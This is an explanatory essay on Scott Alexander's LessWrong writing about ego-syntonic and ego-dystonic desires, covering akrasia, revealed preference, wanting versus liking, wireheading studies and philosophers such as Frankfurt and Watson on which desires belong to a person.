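# Ego-syntonic thoughts and values: Scott Alexander on which desires count as a person's own

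## What did Alexander mean by ego-syntonic values?

In psychoanalysis, a thought, desire or habit is ego-syntonic if a person accepts it as fitting who they are or want to be, and ego-dystonic if they experience it as alien. Scott Alexander, an American essayist who later became a psychiatrist, applied the two terms to everyday conflicts between motives in *Ego syntonic thoughts and values*. He posted it in July 2011 under the name Yvain on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and its failures.

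Alexander had in mind the conflict in someone who says they want to study, sits down to do it, and spends the evening browsing the web. Philosophers call this akrasia, or acting against what one judges best. The person's words suggest that their real desire is to study, while their behavior suggests that it is to browse. Anyone who hopes to give this person what they want has to choose between the two, because blocking the websites helps if the real desire is to study and only annoys them if it is to browse.

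### The clinical terms

Sigmund Freud introduced the distinction in 1914, in his essay on narcissism. His German words were *ichgerecht*, roughly "in keeping with the I", and *ichfremd* or *ichwidrig*, "foreign" or "contrary" to it. The English terms "ego-syntonic" and "ego-dystonic" date from translations of the early 1920s. Freud was describing whether a person's instincts fit with the ego, and he thought people inevitably repressed sexual instincts that clashed with it. Later analysts took more interest in what a patient notices. Anna Freud observed that ego-syntonic defences are harder to expose than ego-dystonic impulses, because the patient is used to the defences and takes them for granted.

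Textbooks usually explain the contrast with two disorders that have similar names. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder have intrusive thoughts and rituals that they mostly do not want, and the thoughts often conflict with their values. People with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder are preoccupied with order, perfection and control, and they generally regard this as reasonable, even admirable. For example, a person with either disorder might line up pencils in the same way, but the person with obsessive-compulsive disorder would hate doing it, while the person with the personality disorder would think other people were sloppy for not doing it.

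The difference matters for treatment. Many personality disorders are ego-syntonic, and they are hard to treat partly because the patient sees nothing that needs fixing. Clinicians also class anorexia as ego-syntonic, since many people with it deny having a problem. In clinical use, then, "ego-syntonic" means that a person accepts something about themselves, whether or not they are right to.

### The Naive Theory and the Cynic's Theory

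Alexander considered the underlying question two years before he used this vocabulary. In *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), he discussed a LessWrong commenter's suggestion that people who complain of akrasia may only be admitting that their real preferences differ from the ones they would like to be known for. The commenter was relying on revealed preference, the economists' term for a preference inferred from what a person does rather than what they say.

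Alexander quotes an example from the economist Bryan Caplan, who holds much the same view. A man loses his wife and children because he drinks. Even if he sincerely prefers the drink, he has every reason to call himself a fool, because he can keep drinking whatever he says, and people pity a repentant drunk but recoil from one who says he likes whiskey better than his family.

Alexander calls this the Cynic's Theory of akrasia. The rival Naive Theory is that the man really wants to stop and that some force from his unconscious mind takes over his actions. Alexander once found the Cynic's Theory plausible but gave it up after asking which part of the mind is supposed to hold the secret preference. It did not seem to be the conscious part, since he had never caught himself enjoying Reddit while plotting to pass for studious. He had also tried techniques against procrastination without telling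 anyone, which makes little sense if he only wanted to look studious. Dieters do not eat cupcakes as soon as they are alone, or if they do, they feel guilty. In a footnote he concedes that his own testimony might be another attempt to look good, so the argument can only persuade readers who recognise the experience.

A Cynic can answer that the preference is unconscious and that the conscious mind sincerely believes its own flattering account. Alexander thinks this is probably true, since people who have fooled themselves are better at fooling others. But he argues that the two theories then describe the same facts. In both, the conscious mind determines what the person says and the unconscious mind determines what the person does. The Naive theorist complains that the unconscious hijacks the person's actions, while the Cynic complains that the conscious mind hijacks the person's thoughts.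 They differ only in which preference they choose to call real and sympathise with.

This equivalence holds only for the self-deceived version of the Cynic's Theory. Caplan describes a drunk who knows what he prefers and hides it, which is a separate factual claim. If it is true, the drunk should relax when nobody is watching. The secret efforts and the guilty cupcakes are evidence against this claim for many people, though perhaps not for all. Caplan has suggested that he never experiences procrastination as akrasia. Alexander found this surprising but was willing to believe it, and guessed that some minds may be unusually well integrated.

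Even where the two theories coincide, the choice between them has consequences. Economists study transactions, which depend on what people do, so they have good professional reasons to treat every other kind of preference as noise. Alexander points out that the phrase "revealed preference" already favours their view, because it implies that a purchase corrects a false belief about what someone wants. He then describes a wealthy liberal who belongs to several environmental organisations and wants higher taxes to pay for conservation, yet cannot bring herself to give up her SUV or sort her rubbish. A Naive theorist will see a committed environmentalist who has a weakness and wants a policy to do what she cannot manage alone. A Cynic will conclude from the car that she cares little about the environment and that her memberships are for show.

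Alexander sides with the Naive Theory and defends it only briefly. He writes that conscious minds are "potentially rational, informed by morality, and qualia-laden", where "qualia-laden" means that it feels like something to be one. He thinks unconscious minds are none of these things, so he sees no reason to care what they think. In a footnote, he adds that when the two disagree, the conscious mind usually represents the person's goals, while the unconscious represents the "goals" of the genome or aims that mattered more in the environment where humans evolved than they do now. The economist Robin Hanson, among others, thought this unfair to the unconscious.

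In the replies, one commenter explained procrastination without dividing the mind. He wants to have done his homework but does not want to be doing it. He compared himself to a hungry rat facing food across an electrified floor. A clever rat crosses at once, because it will have to cross eventually and waiting only adds hunger to the shock. A duller rat waits until the hunger hurts as much as the floor would. This explains the delay well, but not why someone browsing the web instead of working disowns the browsing, which is the part of akrasia that interests Alexander.

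Other commenters tested revealed preference on obsessive-compulsive disorder. Caplan had argued that a compulsive hand-washer would stop if someone held a gun to his head, so he must prefer washing. One reply was that, by the same reasoning, a man with a broken foot merely prefers not to climb the stairs. A reader more sympathetic to Caplan suggested that the hand-washer has an unusual taste for certainty and wants odds of a million to one that his hands are clean, when most people are content with a hundred to one. Most readers who had the disorder did not recognise themselves in this. One had cracked each knuckle sixteen times because the number felt right. Another described touching a red dish on the way out of the house so that a parent would not die, while knowing that the dish made no difference.

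An economist could also describe touching red dishes as a preference, but another commenter observed that one might as well say a willow prefers to lean with the wind. Alexander returned to the dispute in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, after Caplan had extended the analysis to schizophrenia. On Caplan's account, a man who believes that the FBI is after him may prefer a belief that makes him feel important. An analysis that can explain any behaviour as a preference leaves out the evidence that the person with the ritual says, apparently sincerely, that they do not want it.

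### From "conscious" to "ego-syntonic"

The 2011 post is the twelfth of sixteen in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a sequence on models of the human mind. In the opening post, which has the same title, Alexander imagines a robot that sweeps a camera around and fires a laser at whatever registers as blue. The robot has no goal and only runs its program. Onlookers conclude that it aims to rid the world of blue, but it will shoot at a blue hologram forever and ignore the projector, and with a colour-inverting lens over its camera it will shoot at yellow things instead. The rest of the sequence is about how far people, too, run programs rather than pursue goals.

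By 15 July 2011 Alexander was again defending the conscious mind against the unconscious, and a reader objected to those terms. The reader argued that there is no single unconscious, only many separate processes, any of which may be conscious one moment and dormant the next. Annoyance with a friend, for example, can lie inactive for weeks and then occupy a person's attention. The processes that select which thoughts reach awareness are also unconscious. Someone in the thread agreed that "ego syntonic" and "ego dystonic" were probably better terms, and two days later Alexander published a post built on them.

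The change matters because a rule that favours the conscious mind would count a smoker's craving for a cigarette, which is fully conscious, among the smoker's real desires. The craving differs from those desires because the smoker rejects it. The new terms also allow a desire's status to change over time. Another reader in the thread noted that his wish to read a website about television clichés was ego-dystonic when he had a job interview to prepare for and ego-syntonic once the interview was over.

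### The argument of the 2011 post

Alexander begins *Ego syntonic thoughts and values* with a scene from a book. Two friends, whom he calls John and Lisa, are dying of poison and have enough antidote for one. John holds Lisa down and forces what he thinks is the antidote into her mouth, but she has already swapped it for a lookalike and slipped the real one into his drink. Each wanted to save the other and spare them the guilt of having chosen to survive. Alexander suggests that a person's brain might be this kind of friend.

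This reasoning comes from the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers's hypothesis about self-deception. People can be very good at detecting lies, so someone who believes a useful falsehood will tell it more convincingly than someone who knows better. On this hypothesis, people are more persuasive when they are not conscious of some of the facts.

But some desires are too obvious to hide. A heroin addict eventually notices his addiction, and no friend will believe that he takes heroin every day by coincidence. Alexander proposes that such a desire can still appear in a different form, as something that happens to the person. He illustrates the clinical terms with an addict and an astronaut, who both have a strong desire and act on it. The astronaut says that she loves the work and strove for years to get it, while the addict says that he hates heroin but somehow feels compelled to keep taking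 it.

Alexander then returns to the antidote example, but now supposes that Lisa would have asked for the antidote and afterwards thought herself a bad person. By forcing it on her, John gives her what she wanted and spares her the guilt of choosing it. Alexander means the addict's case to work the same way. The addict is going to get the heroin regardless. If the desire feels like an attack from outside, he can sincerely tell a sympathetic story about wanting to stay clean for his family. Otherwise he would have to say that he likes heroin more than supporting them.

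On Alexander's account, willpower is how a conflict between motives feels to someone who identifies with one of them, rather than an extra faculty that helps the better side. A heroin addict craves the drug because it is intensely rewarding, but he also worries that it leads to poverty, lost friends, ruined health and death. Worrying about those harms makes a good impression on other people, so the worries feel like his own, while the craving does not. He therefore feels that he has exerted willpower if the worries win, and that he didn't have enough if the craving wins.

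The last step is the most speculative, as Alexander acknowledges. Some desires or thoughts may be so unacceptable that even calling them compulsions is too damning. While working briefly in a psychiatric hospital, he met patients almost daily who heard voices telling them to kill people, but few whose voices suggested something harmless, such as going fishing. He reports a theory that such a voice is an obsessive thought pushed so far away that it seems to belong to someone else. He adds that a similar explanation might apply to multiple personality disorder, though he notes that psychiatrists dispute whether the disorder exists.

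In the post of 17 July, Alexander explains why people sort their desires by whether they are ego-syntonic, but he does not say that the ego-syntonic ones are the real ones. He had said something close to that in 2009 and again two days before the post, when he used examples about cookies and astronauts to argue that ego-syntonic goals behave more like genuine preferences. His explanation is hard to square with his verdict in favour of the conscious mind. If a desire feels like one's own because it is presentable, that feeling is evidence of what other people approve of. An addict who was always going to get his heroin also looks much like Caplan's drunk, except that he lacks the drunk's self-knowledge.

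### What readers objected to

Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to LessWrong, disputed the link between whether others accept a desire and whether it feels like one's own. He argued that people consciously pursue many things that those around them condemn, and that the social acceptability of most endorsed goals proves little, because most of them are also "non-homicidal". Another reader added that people in one society variously endorse utilitarianism, egoism and Christian rules of duty, which is hard to explain if conscious values simply follow social approval. That reader allowed that the divide may have begun as signalling, but suggested that values now spread for many reasons, including how well they fit people's existing intuitions. These objections seem right. They weaken Alexander's explanation of the divide, but the divide remains, since the addict and the astronaut would still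 experience their desires differently if it had another cause.

A commenter called MixedNuts asked what guilt would be for if the mind could escape it. If guilt exists to show other people that one can be trusted, a way out of it makes it worthless. Alexander answered that the framing was what mattered and that guilt might well persist. His example was a pastor caught in a homosexual affair, who will speak of temptations he cannot control, enter some kind of "therapy", and win forgiveness, probably feeling guilty throughout. When a reader pointed out that this contradicted the post, Alexander changed "guilt" to "social stigma" in the passage on heroin. The correction weakens part of his analogy, because John and Lisa were protecting each other from guilt and had no audience to impress.

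The evidence from the hospital held up least well. Two readers noted that people seldom end up on a psychiatric ward because a voice suggested going fishing, so a ward is a poor place to learn what voices usually say. Another commenter cited work by Simon Jones and Charles Fernyhough, who propose a different mechanism. They argue that inner speech is an action, that the brain normally predicts the results of its own actions, and that when this prediction fails, inner speech feels as if it came from somebody else. They mention that patients can disrupt their voices by opening their mouths, which fits a fault in the control of speech and has no obvious connection with shame. If they are right, a thought can feel alien even when its content is respectable.

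The longest exchange began with a reader who had two sets of goals and could not disown either. One side wanted a quiet, withdrawn life of mild entertainment. The other had demanding ambitions and hated the waste. Each took over for about three months at a time and claimed to be the victim of the other. The reader had tried contracts between the two, meditation, drugs, and publicly declaring one side to be the only true self, which worked for a few weeks. When someone asked whether he identified with both or consciously supported one, he answered, "They are both 'me'". Unlike Alexander's addict, he did not know which of his desires he would like to be rid of.

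## How can a value be told from an urge, and what follows for wireheading?

Advising people to pick the way of life that feels like their own does little to help someone who cannot say which of two is really theirs. In another post in the *Blue-Minimizing Robot* sequence, Alexander suggested telling a preference from an urge by what the person would do as well as by what they feel. He was answering Robin Hanson and others, who thought the conscious mind should strike a fair bargain with the unconscious.

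Alexander replied that bargaining only makes sense with something that has preferences. Even if the heat of cities reliably drew tornadoes to them, it would be silly to offer tornadoes a few empty villages in exchange for sparing other towns. He thought a dieter's craving for a cookie was similarly a tendency to act in a certain way, with no aim behind it.

### Two buttons and a missed chance

To show this, he compared the dieter with Timmy, a boy who wants to be an astronaut, and asked three questions about each.

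| | The dieter and the cookie | Timmy and space |
|---|---|---|
| Would he press a button that delivers the thing? | No. With no cookie in front of him, he has no urge to press a button that teleports one from the shop to his stomach. | Yes. |
| Would he press a button that removes the desire? | Yes, without hesitation. | No, because then he would not become an astronaut. |
| If something distracted him and he missed his chance, would he be upset later? | No. It would not bother him that he had eaten one cookie fewer. | Yes. He would be angry to have missed the applications. |

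The reasoning comes from the example of the blue-minimizing robot, which fires at blue things but does not push the world towards any particular state once its circumstances change. Someone who prefers an outcome has a reason to take any route to it, so the preference should persist when the route changes, when nothing reminds them of it, and after a delay. The dieter's urge depends on seeing a cookie, so he loses nothing he cares about if a friend hides the cookies, whereas hiding the application forms would do Timmy real harm.

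Alexander claims only that ego-syntonic goals behave like preferences to some degree. For example, many people believe that helping others is the most important thing in life but give away far less than half their income. A reader suggested that ego-dystonic desires also vary by degree. The reader would never want to act on his desire to punch someone who had outbid him on eBay. But he disowned many other desires only because they interfered with something more important, and he expected to stop disowning them if he achieved his main goals more often.

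Heroin fits the tests less neatly than cookies do. An addict might well press a button that delivered heroin, and in withdrawal he would be very upset to have missed a dose. One reader asked why, if the craving is not a preference, addicts find it so hard to check themselves into rehab. Another answered that rehab is long and unpleasant, probably lowers the addict's status, and brings its benefit only far in the future. That seems right, so an addict who avoids rehab might still press a button that removed the craving without those drawbacks.

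An addict's craving can look like a preference on two of the tests and like an urge on the other. A commenter who compared heroin with peace on earth used only the removal button. He would happily erase a desire for heroin and consider the problem solved, but he would not erase his desire for peace. The removal button probably deserves the most weight, because it distinguishes caring about something from merely being bothered by the desire for it.

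### Wanting, liking and approving

Elsewhere in the same sequence, Alexander separates three attitudes that the word "desire" runs together. Wanting is being motivated to get or do something, liking is feeling pleasure when it happens, and approving is his word for ego-syntonic thought. Any of the three can occur without the others, which gives eight combinations. He found an example of each, including these five:

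| Example | Wanting | Liking | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin, for an addict who wishes he weren't addicted | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disc golf, which Alexander played every day and found infuriating | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coffee, for a friend who no longer enjoyed it or got a boost from it | Yes | No | No |
| Reading non-fiction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Working in a soup kitchen | No | No | Yes |

The answers vary from person to person. Some readers said volunteering made them very happy, so for them the soup kitchen would belong in another row.

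Alexander thinks that when people talk about goals they find hard to achieve, they usually mean things they approve of but do not want. Approval motivates people only mildly, because acting on it improves their self-image. That is enough to make someone move an arm or say a sentence, which takes almost no effort, but not to learn Swahili, because the effort of studying outweighs the small reward of feeling studious.

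People get around this by using easy actions to influence hard ones. A dieter leaves the sweets in the shop, so giving in later would mean going back for them. A woman who overspends freezes her credit cards in a block of ice. Alexander also suggests telling friends about a plan, so dropping it would be embarrassing. One reader warned that announcing a goal may make people less likely to pursue it. Another guessed that announcing "I will become a writer" might do harm, while "I'm going to be writing this evening" might help.

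This theory is a problem for the button tests. Pressing a button takes no effort, so on Alexander's own account approval should largely decide whether someone presses it. Approved desires should therefore do well on the tests, so their success is weak evidence that they are a person's real preferences. Timmy might press the astronaut button at once and still skip every mathematics lesson. An economist who trusts revealed preference would say the lessons are the better test, because attending them takes effort.

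### Where the tests go wrong

The test can also give different results for the same desire at different times. The reader who disowned his wish to browse a website before a job interview, and welcomed it afterwards, might have pressed the removal button in the morning and regretted it by the evening. One could reply that he had two desires, one to browse instead of preparing and one to browse in order to relax, and that he rejected only the first. The test then still works, but nobody can classify "wanting to browse" without knowing what else the person has to do that day.

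Another commenter questioned the test of whether a person is upset later. He imagined a machine that cares only about making as many paperclips as possible. If a supernova destroyed some of its factories, the machine would lose many paperclips but have no reason to get angry. He concluded that human anger over a frustrated goal is probably a social signal, and shows only that the person holds the goal consciously. Others replied that such a machine might retaliate against a thief to deter others, and that people too are angrier at a culprit than at bad luck.

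If the commenter is right, Timmy's anger adds little, since everyone already knew he consciously wanted to be an astronaut. What he does next would be more informative. If he looks up the next deadline when nobody is watching, then regardless of what purpose his anger served, he is still trying to get to space.

A person may refuse to press the removal button even if they don't endorse the desire it would remove. In a later discussion, a reader imagined a device that would rewire his brain so that he stopped wanting and liking chocolate and wanted and liked aubergines instead. He didn't approve of liking chocolate any more than he would approve of liking aubergines, but he would refuse because he didn't want anyone rewiring his brain.

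Refusing to give up a desire is therefore weaker evidence than being eager to lose it. Timmy's refusal counts for more than the chocolate lover's because his reason is that he would not become an astronaut. But if reasons matter, the test depends on what people say about themselves, and Alexander's button was supposed to reduce that dependence.

### Can anyone measure the difference?

Psychologists have mostly studied the distinction by asking people about unwanted thoughts. In *Ego-Syntonicity and Ego-Dystonicity Associated with Upsetting Intrusive Cognitions*, Belloch, Roncero and Perpiñá (2012) had 349 people rate their most upsetting obsessional intrusive thought and their most upsetting intrusive thought about eating, exercise or appearance. Roncero Sanchis's doctoral thesis, *Los trastornos de la conducta alimentaria y el espectro obsesivo-compulsivo* (2011), reports that most participants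 were young, with an average age of 23, and that many were psychology students in Valencia or the students' friends and relatives.

Each participant filled in two 27-item questionnaires with opposite meanings. One included "I am repulsed by this thought" and the other "I like to think this". Three groups of items covered whether the thought was desirable, whether it was rational and in character, and whether it was moral.

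Roncero Sanchis concluded that ego-syntonicity and ego-dystonicity are related but distinct, and that researchers should measure them separately. Scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of only −0.46 for the eating thoughts and −0.31 for the obsessional ones. If the two qualities were opposite ends of one scale, the correlation should have been close to −1.

Belloch and colleagues go further and describe both kinds of thought as ego-syntonic and ego-dystonic at once, because people found them in keeping with their personality but undesirable. The averages support this only weakly. On a scale from 0 to 5, the eating thoughts averaged 2.50 for rationality and fit with the person's character, and 2.02 for undesirability. The thesis interprets the same scores to mean that the thoughts were neither ego-syntonic nor ego-dystonic for this group.

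The pattern is much clearer among patients. The thesis also covers 98 women with eating disorders, 92 of whom had their most unpleasant eating thought at least once a week. On average, those 92 rated the thought 3.12 for rationality and fit, and 4.09 for undesirability. This complicates the textbook view of anorexia as ego-syntonic. It also shows that the definition is ambiguous, because it covers thoughts that fit who a person is *or* wants to be. These women recognised the thought as typical of them and still did not want it, so they might press the removal button for a thought that did not feel alien.

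The questionnaires seem reliable. *Exploring predictors of aggressive intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts* reports that answers to an adapted version of the 27 ego-dystonic items agreed closely with one another. But Belloch's participants were rating the thoughts that upset them most, not an ambition like Timmy's, so the results are better evidence of how people reject a thought than of how they endorse a goal.

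In *Towards a computational account of egodystonia*, Lai, Hauser and Huys (2025) tried to produce ego-dystonic feelings in healthy volunteers by giving them a task, recording their behaviour and asking about their experience. Volunteers with more obsessive-compulsive traits reported stronger ego-dystonic feelings. According to the researchers' computational model of the task, these feelings depended on what people thought would happen if they did not act. The feelings did not depend on how much reward was available or how often people acted.

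This resembles the case of the person who touched a red dish so that a parent would not die. It is less like the cases of the cookie and the heroin, where people are drawn by an expected reward. People may therefore disown their actions for more than one reason, and a result about feared consequences may not apply to cravings.

### What the electrode stimulates

Cravings are the main issue in wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward system directly instead of obtaining the things that normally trigger it. *What is wireheading* traces the term to experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate their own brains through electrodes. Some kept pressing until they died of hunger or thirst. *Wireheading* (Taylor, 2012) attributes the word itself to Larry Niven's science fiction.

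Taylor describes how Robert Heath, at Tulane University, put electrodes into 26 patients between 1950 and 1952. Heath later told an interviewer that, unlike the rats, people who feel good do not stimulate themselves constantly, and that the stimulation has a large effect only when they are depressed.

In 2010 Alexander asked whether an animal that will do anything for more stimulation is happy, as it appears to be. He had noticed that after one Pringle he badly wanted a second, although the crisps tasted no better than before. He had also once tried to write a novel and loved every second of it, but he never got past the second chapter because he could not make himself sit down and start.

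Research on rats suggests that these are not just quirks of his. Alexander describes a University of Michigan study in which researchers disabled the circuits for wanting and liking separately. They treated lip-licking over tasty food as a sign of liking. Rats with the liking circuit disabled ate as much as before but stopped licking their lips. Those with the wanting circuit disabled seemed to enjoy food when they got it but made little effort to find it. On this account, wanting depends mainly on dopamine, and liking on the brain's own opioids.

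More recent work at Michigan has produced wanting without any plausible pleasure. In 2020 Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Kent Berridge stimulated part of the amygdala in rats whenever the animals encountered a rod that gave painful electric shocks. The rats became attracted to the rod and shocked themselves on it repeatedly. Rats can't report how they feel, but it is hard to believe that these rats enjoyed the shocks.

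A person could therefore pay for an electrode and get a lifelong craving with no happiness. That is a good reason to place the electrode carefully, but it does not rule out wireheading in general. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* points out that surgeons could presumably work out what each circuit does and aim for pleasure, or for pleasure and desire together.

Even a perfectly pleasant electrode would not give Timmy what he wants, because it would only make him feel as if he had reached space while he stayed on the ground. A commenter made the same point about a paperclip machine that could set its own estimate of the number of paperclips to something enormous. If the machine's goal is paperclips, it has no reason to do this, because changing the estimate makes no new ones. Another commenter doubted that people work this way. He thought that human minds are driven by reward and that people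 who say they don't want to be wireheads may be mistaken about themselves. The tests at least allow for people who want things outside their own heads, as most people say they do.

### Three possible wireheads

The first case is someone who already has an electrode, craves the next burst of stimulation, and wishes they didn't. They will press the button that delivers it, just as the heroin addict would take heroin. But they would also press a button that removed the craving, and would not then regret missing the stimulation. On Alexander's criterion the craving is an urge, however strong, so it gives no reason to keep the current on. This holds even if the stimulation is pleasant, just as the addict's craving is an urge even though the addict likes heroin.

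Other people approve of the idea before trying it. Taylor quotes the Dalai Lama, who told a neuroscience congress in 2005 that if an electrode could free him of negative emotions without risk, and without impairing his intelligence or critical mind, "I would be the first patient". If he meant it, he would press the delivery button, be disappointed to miss the operation, and have no reason to erase the wish. The criterion permits his electrode if it meets his conditions, but not one that left him like the rats that starved or gave him craving instead of the calm he had agreed to.

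The last person refuses the electrode, has it forced on them, and then approves of it. *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* raises a case like this, in which someone who did not want stimulation may develop an even stronger preference for it not to stop. If they only crave more, they are in the same position as the unwilling wirehead. But suppose they sincerely endorse their new life. Before the operation, they would have refused the stimulation and gladly removed any desire for it. Now they would accept the stimulation, refuse to have the desire removed, and be upset if the current failed.

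Alexander's tests don't specify whether to use a person's earlier or later answers. If the earlier answers always count, nobody can discover that they were wrong to refuse something, as a reluctant volunteer might after a good day at the soup kitchen. If the later answers always count, anyone could justify forcing an electrode on people by making it also produce approval. The wirehead would now refuse to have the desire removed, but that doesn't help much, since the chocolate lover would refuse too.

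## Why should the desires a person endorses have more authority?

The wirehead who comes to approve of an electrode implanted by force is a hard case only if a person's approval has some authority. Alexander defended that authority in a couple of sentences in 2009, but philosophers had been arguing about it since the early 1970s.

### The unwilling addict

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He starts from the observation that people, apparently unlike other animals, have desires about their own desires. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting not to want it is a second-order desire.

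A second-order desire can be a wish to feel a desire without acting on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand them, though he has no wish to take it. A person has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition when they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. He thinks that having such volitions is essential to being a person, and he calls a creature without them a "wanton". A wanton may reason cleverly about how to get what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires it acts on.

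Frankfurt then compares two addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in. Both may want the drug and also want to refrain. One is a wanton, who has no stake in which desire wins. The other hates his addiction and tries everything to overcome it. Frankfurt argues that the unwilling addict, by taking a side, makes one desire "more truly his own" and withdraws from the other, so it makes sense for him to say that the force moving him is not his. Alexander's heroin addict closely resembles this unwilling addict. Alexander explains the addict's protest by the good impression it makes on other people, while Frankfurt takes it to show which desire he sides with.

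Frankfurt also discusses a willing addict, who is just as unable to stop but is glad to be addicted. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, points out that the pair separates self-control from self-expression, which usually go together. Neither addict controls what he does, but they differ in whether taking the drug expresses who they are. Frankfurt excuses only the unwilling one, so for him endorsement matters even when a person lacks self-control.

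His theory is about which desires belong to a person, and it leaves open whether those desires should override the person's other desires. He does not claim that endorsed desires are wise, and in a footnote he allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake.

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) agreed that people identify with some of their desires but denied that second-order desires explain this. A second-order desire is still a desire, so adding one to a conflict only adds another contender. Someone could also be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them won. A third-order desire would raise the same problem.

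Frankfurt anticipated this objection. He wrote that when a person commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question arises. Watson thought this was either arbitrary or an admission that commitment is what gives a desire its authority. If commitment does that, people could commit themselves directly to a course of action, and the orders of desire would hardly matter. Watson seems to be right. A student deciding how to spend the evening usually asks whether studying is worthwhile, and only then, if at all, which desire he wants to act on.

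Watson instead distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby, and a losing squash player may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees any good in the act, not even a small good outweighed by other considerations. For Watson, a person's values are the aims and principles that, when calm and not deceiving themselves, they would say make for a good and defensible life.

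People can disown any one of these values, but only by relying on others they still hold. Nobody can reject all of them at once, because they would have no values left on which to base the objection. But an addict can reject his craving and still know what he thinks about everything else. This is probably the best argument for giving endorsed desires authority. Alexander came close to it in 2011, when he restated his case for the conscious mind half as a joke, saying that the conscious part of his mind was writing the post and so was naturally on its own side.

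But the argument only shows that people must use their own values when they deliberate. A friend or doctor has a different standpoint and needs another reason to defer to those values. The argument is also of little help to the LessWrong reader who alternated between a quiet self and an ambitious one. Watson suspected that a person split severely enough between two standpoints in effect has no standpoint.

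### Can a person bargain with a craving?

Robin Hanson wanted the conscious mind to compromise with the unconscious. In the comments on *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, he complained that everyone he had recently tried to persuade preferred "vigilant internal war". He also thought Alexander's argument was circular, because it assumed that conscious goals belong to the person and unconscious goals to the genome, and because Alexander's evidence that his conscious mind was more rational and moral consisted of his conscious mind's opinions.

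Alexander replied that one could dismiss any belief this way, including his belief that he understands evolution better than a creationist does. That is fair, but Hanson also wanted a comparison, and Alexander had mostly listed the failings of one side. For example, Alexander has obsessive-compulsive disorder, and he described an urge to close a door eighty-two times or feel uncomfortable for the rest of the day. He saw no reason to give "miswired circuits in the basal ganglia" the respect he would give a person.

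Hanson's general argument for preferring peace was that every side in a conflict can expect to get more from a compromise than from all-out war. Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib (2009) whether some people might have an advantage in fighting. One of his readers worked out when Hanson would be right. Fighting uses up resources, so as long as nobody overestimates their chances, some deal gives each side what it could expect from fighting plus a share of what the fight would have wasted. The reader later added that both sides must be honest about their goals and the prize must be divisible. Hanson accepted that some deals are impossible to enforce.

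A person cannot enforce a bargain with his own desires. If a dieter allows himself a cookie on Sunday, he cannot make the craving leave him alone on Monday in return. Alexander made this point by comparing such desires to tornadoes, which cannot accept terms or keep them. He did not conclude that people should suppress every urge. Fire services now allow controlled burns because putting out every wildfire leaves more fuel for the next one. They do this to limit the damage, not because they owe the fire anything, and a weekly cookie might be sensible for the same reason. Hanson and Alexander could both approve of the cookie and still disagree about whether the dieter owes it to anyone.

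Some readers thought parts of the unconscious do bargain. One had made deals with himself that worked when nothing else had, though he sometimes got away with breaking them. Another replied that these parts of the mind cannot follow long plans and do not want the same thing from one day to the next, which makes them bad trading partners. In the 2009 discussion, a commenter with a background in programming compared urges to the features that clients ask for. A good programmer finds out what the client needs the feature for, and can often meet that need better. Someone who watches television until midnight before a job interview may need relief from worry more than he needs television. Alexander was happy to accept this as practical advice, as long as it did not mean he owed his unconscious the consideration he would owe a friend.

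One reader raised a stronger objection, arguing that conscious moral principles are attempts to model unconscious reactions. On this view, people notice what they approve of, turn it into a principle, and follow the principle until a philosopher shows that it implies something appalling. For example, the principle of maximising total happiness implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion, and many people revise the principle because of their reaction to it.

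If this is right, it would be foolish to ignore a reaction just because it conflicts with a principle someone endorses. But the two sides still aren't equal, because unconscious reactions supply much of the evidence and the person decides which of them should count. Someone who revises a principle because of one reaction may still decide that a fear of haunted houses shouldn't count.

### When the endorsed side looks wrong

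A patient with anorexia may think of her thinness as an achievement and her hunger as a weakness. She fits Frankfurt's account, because she wants her desire to refuse food to prevail over her hunger. On Alexander's tests, her hunger may well count as an urge, because she would gladly press a button to remove it. A friend who wanted to support the "real" her would then apparently have to help her starve.

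Watson offers the best reply, which is that some conditions, such as drunkenness, temporarily distort what people judge to be good as well as what they want. Starvation could do the same. If the patient regains weight and is horrified by her earlier views, those views were not her settled values, just as a drunk's opinions are not his. However, anorexia can last for years, which leaves her few calm moments in which to judge what she values. Many patients do not need this defence because they already dislike their thoughts about eating, like the women in Roncero Sanchis's thesis. When a patient fully endorses her illness, a doctor who intervenes is probably doing so for the simpler reason that she may die.

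In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discusses a case of the opposite kind from Mark Twain's novel. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery, and his conscience torments him because he believes he is stealing from Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. He sets out to turn Jim in, but when he meets men hunting for runaways, he can't do it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he concludes that he is too weak to do right, not that slavery is wrong. If a person's values are the desires he endorses, then Huck's conscience expresses his values and his sympathy for Jim is a lapse.

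Bennett contrasts Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who praised his men for carrying out mass murder despite their human feelings. Bennett concludes that people should check their principles against their sympathies, though he does not think sympathy should always win. Nomy Arpaly goes further in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), arguing that Huck deserves moral credit because he is responding to the fact that Jim is a person, even though he could not state this as a reason. On her view, Huck's sympathy is more rational than his conscience because it responds to something his principles leave out.

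A defender of endorsement can reply that Huck may not endorse his conscience. Watson says that people can absorb attitudes from their upbringing without valuing what those attitudes recommend. Someone taught that divorce is wicked may feel guilty about leaving a marriage while seeing no reason to stay in it. Perhaps Huck has likewise only absorbed the rules of a slave-owning town. But he sincerely believes those rules and has no other moral view to set against them. It seems that the bad principles were his own, and that he did better by failing to live up to them. Frankfurt could accept this, because he never said that a person's own side was the right side. Alexander would find it harder to accept, since he sided with the conscious mind partly because morality informs it.

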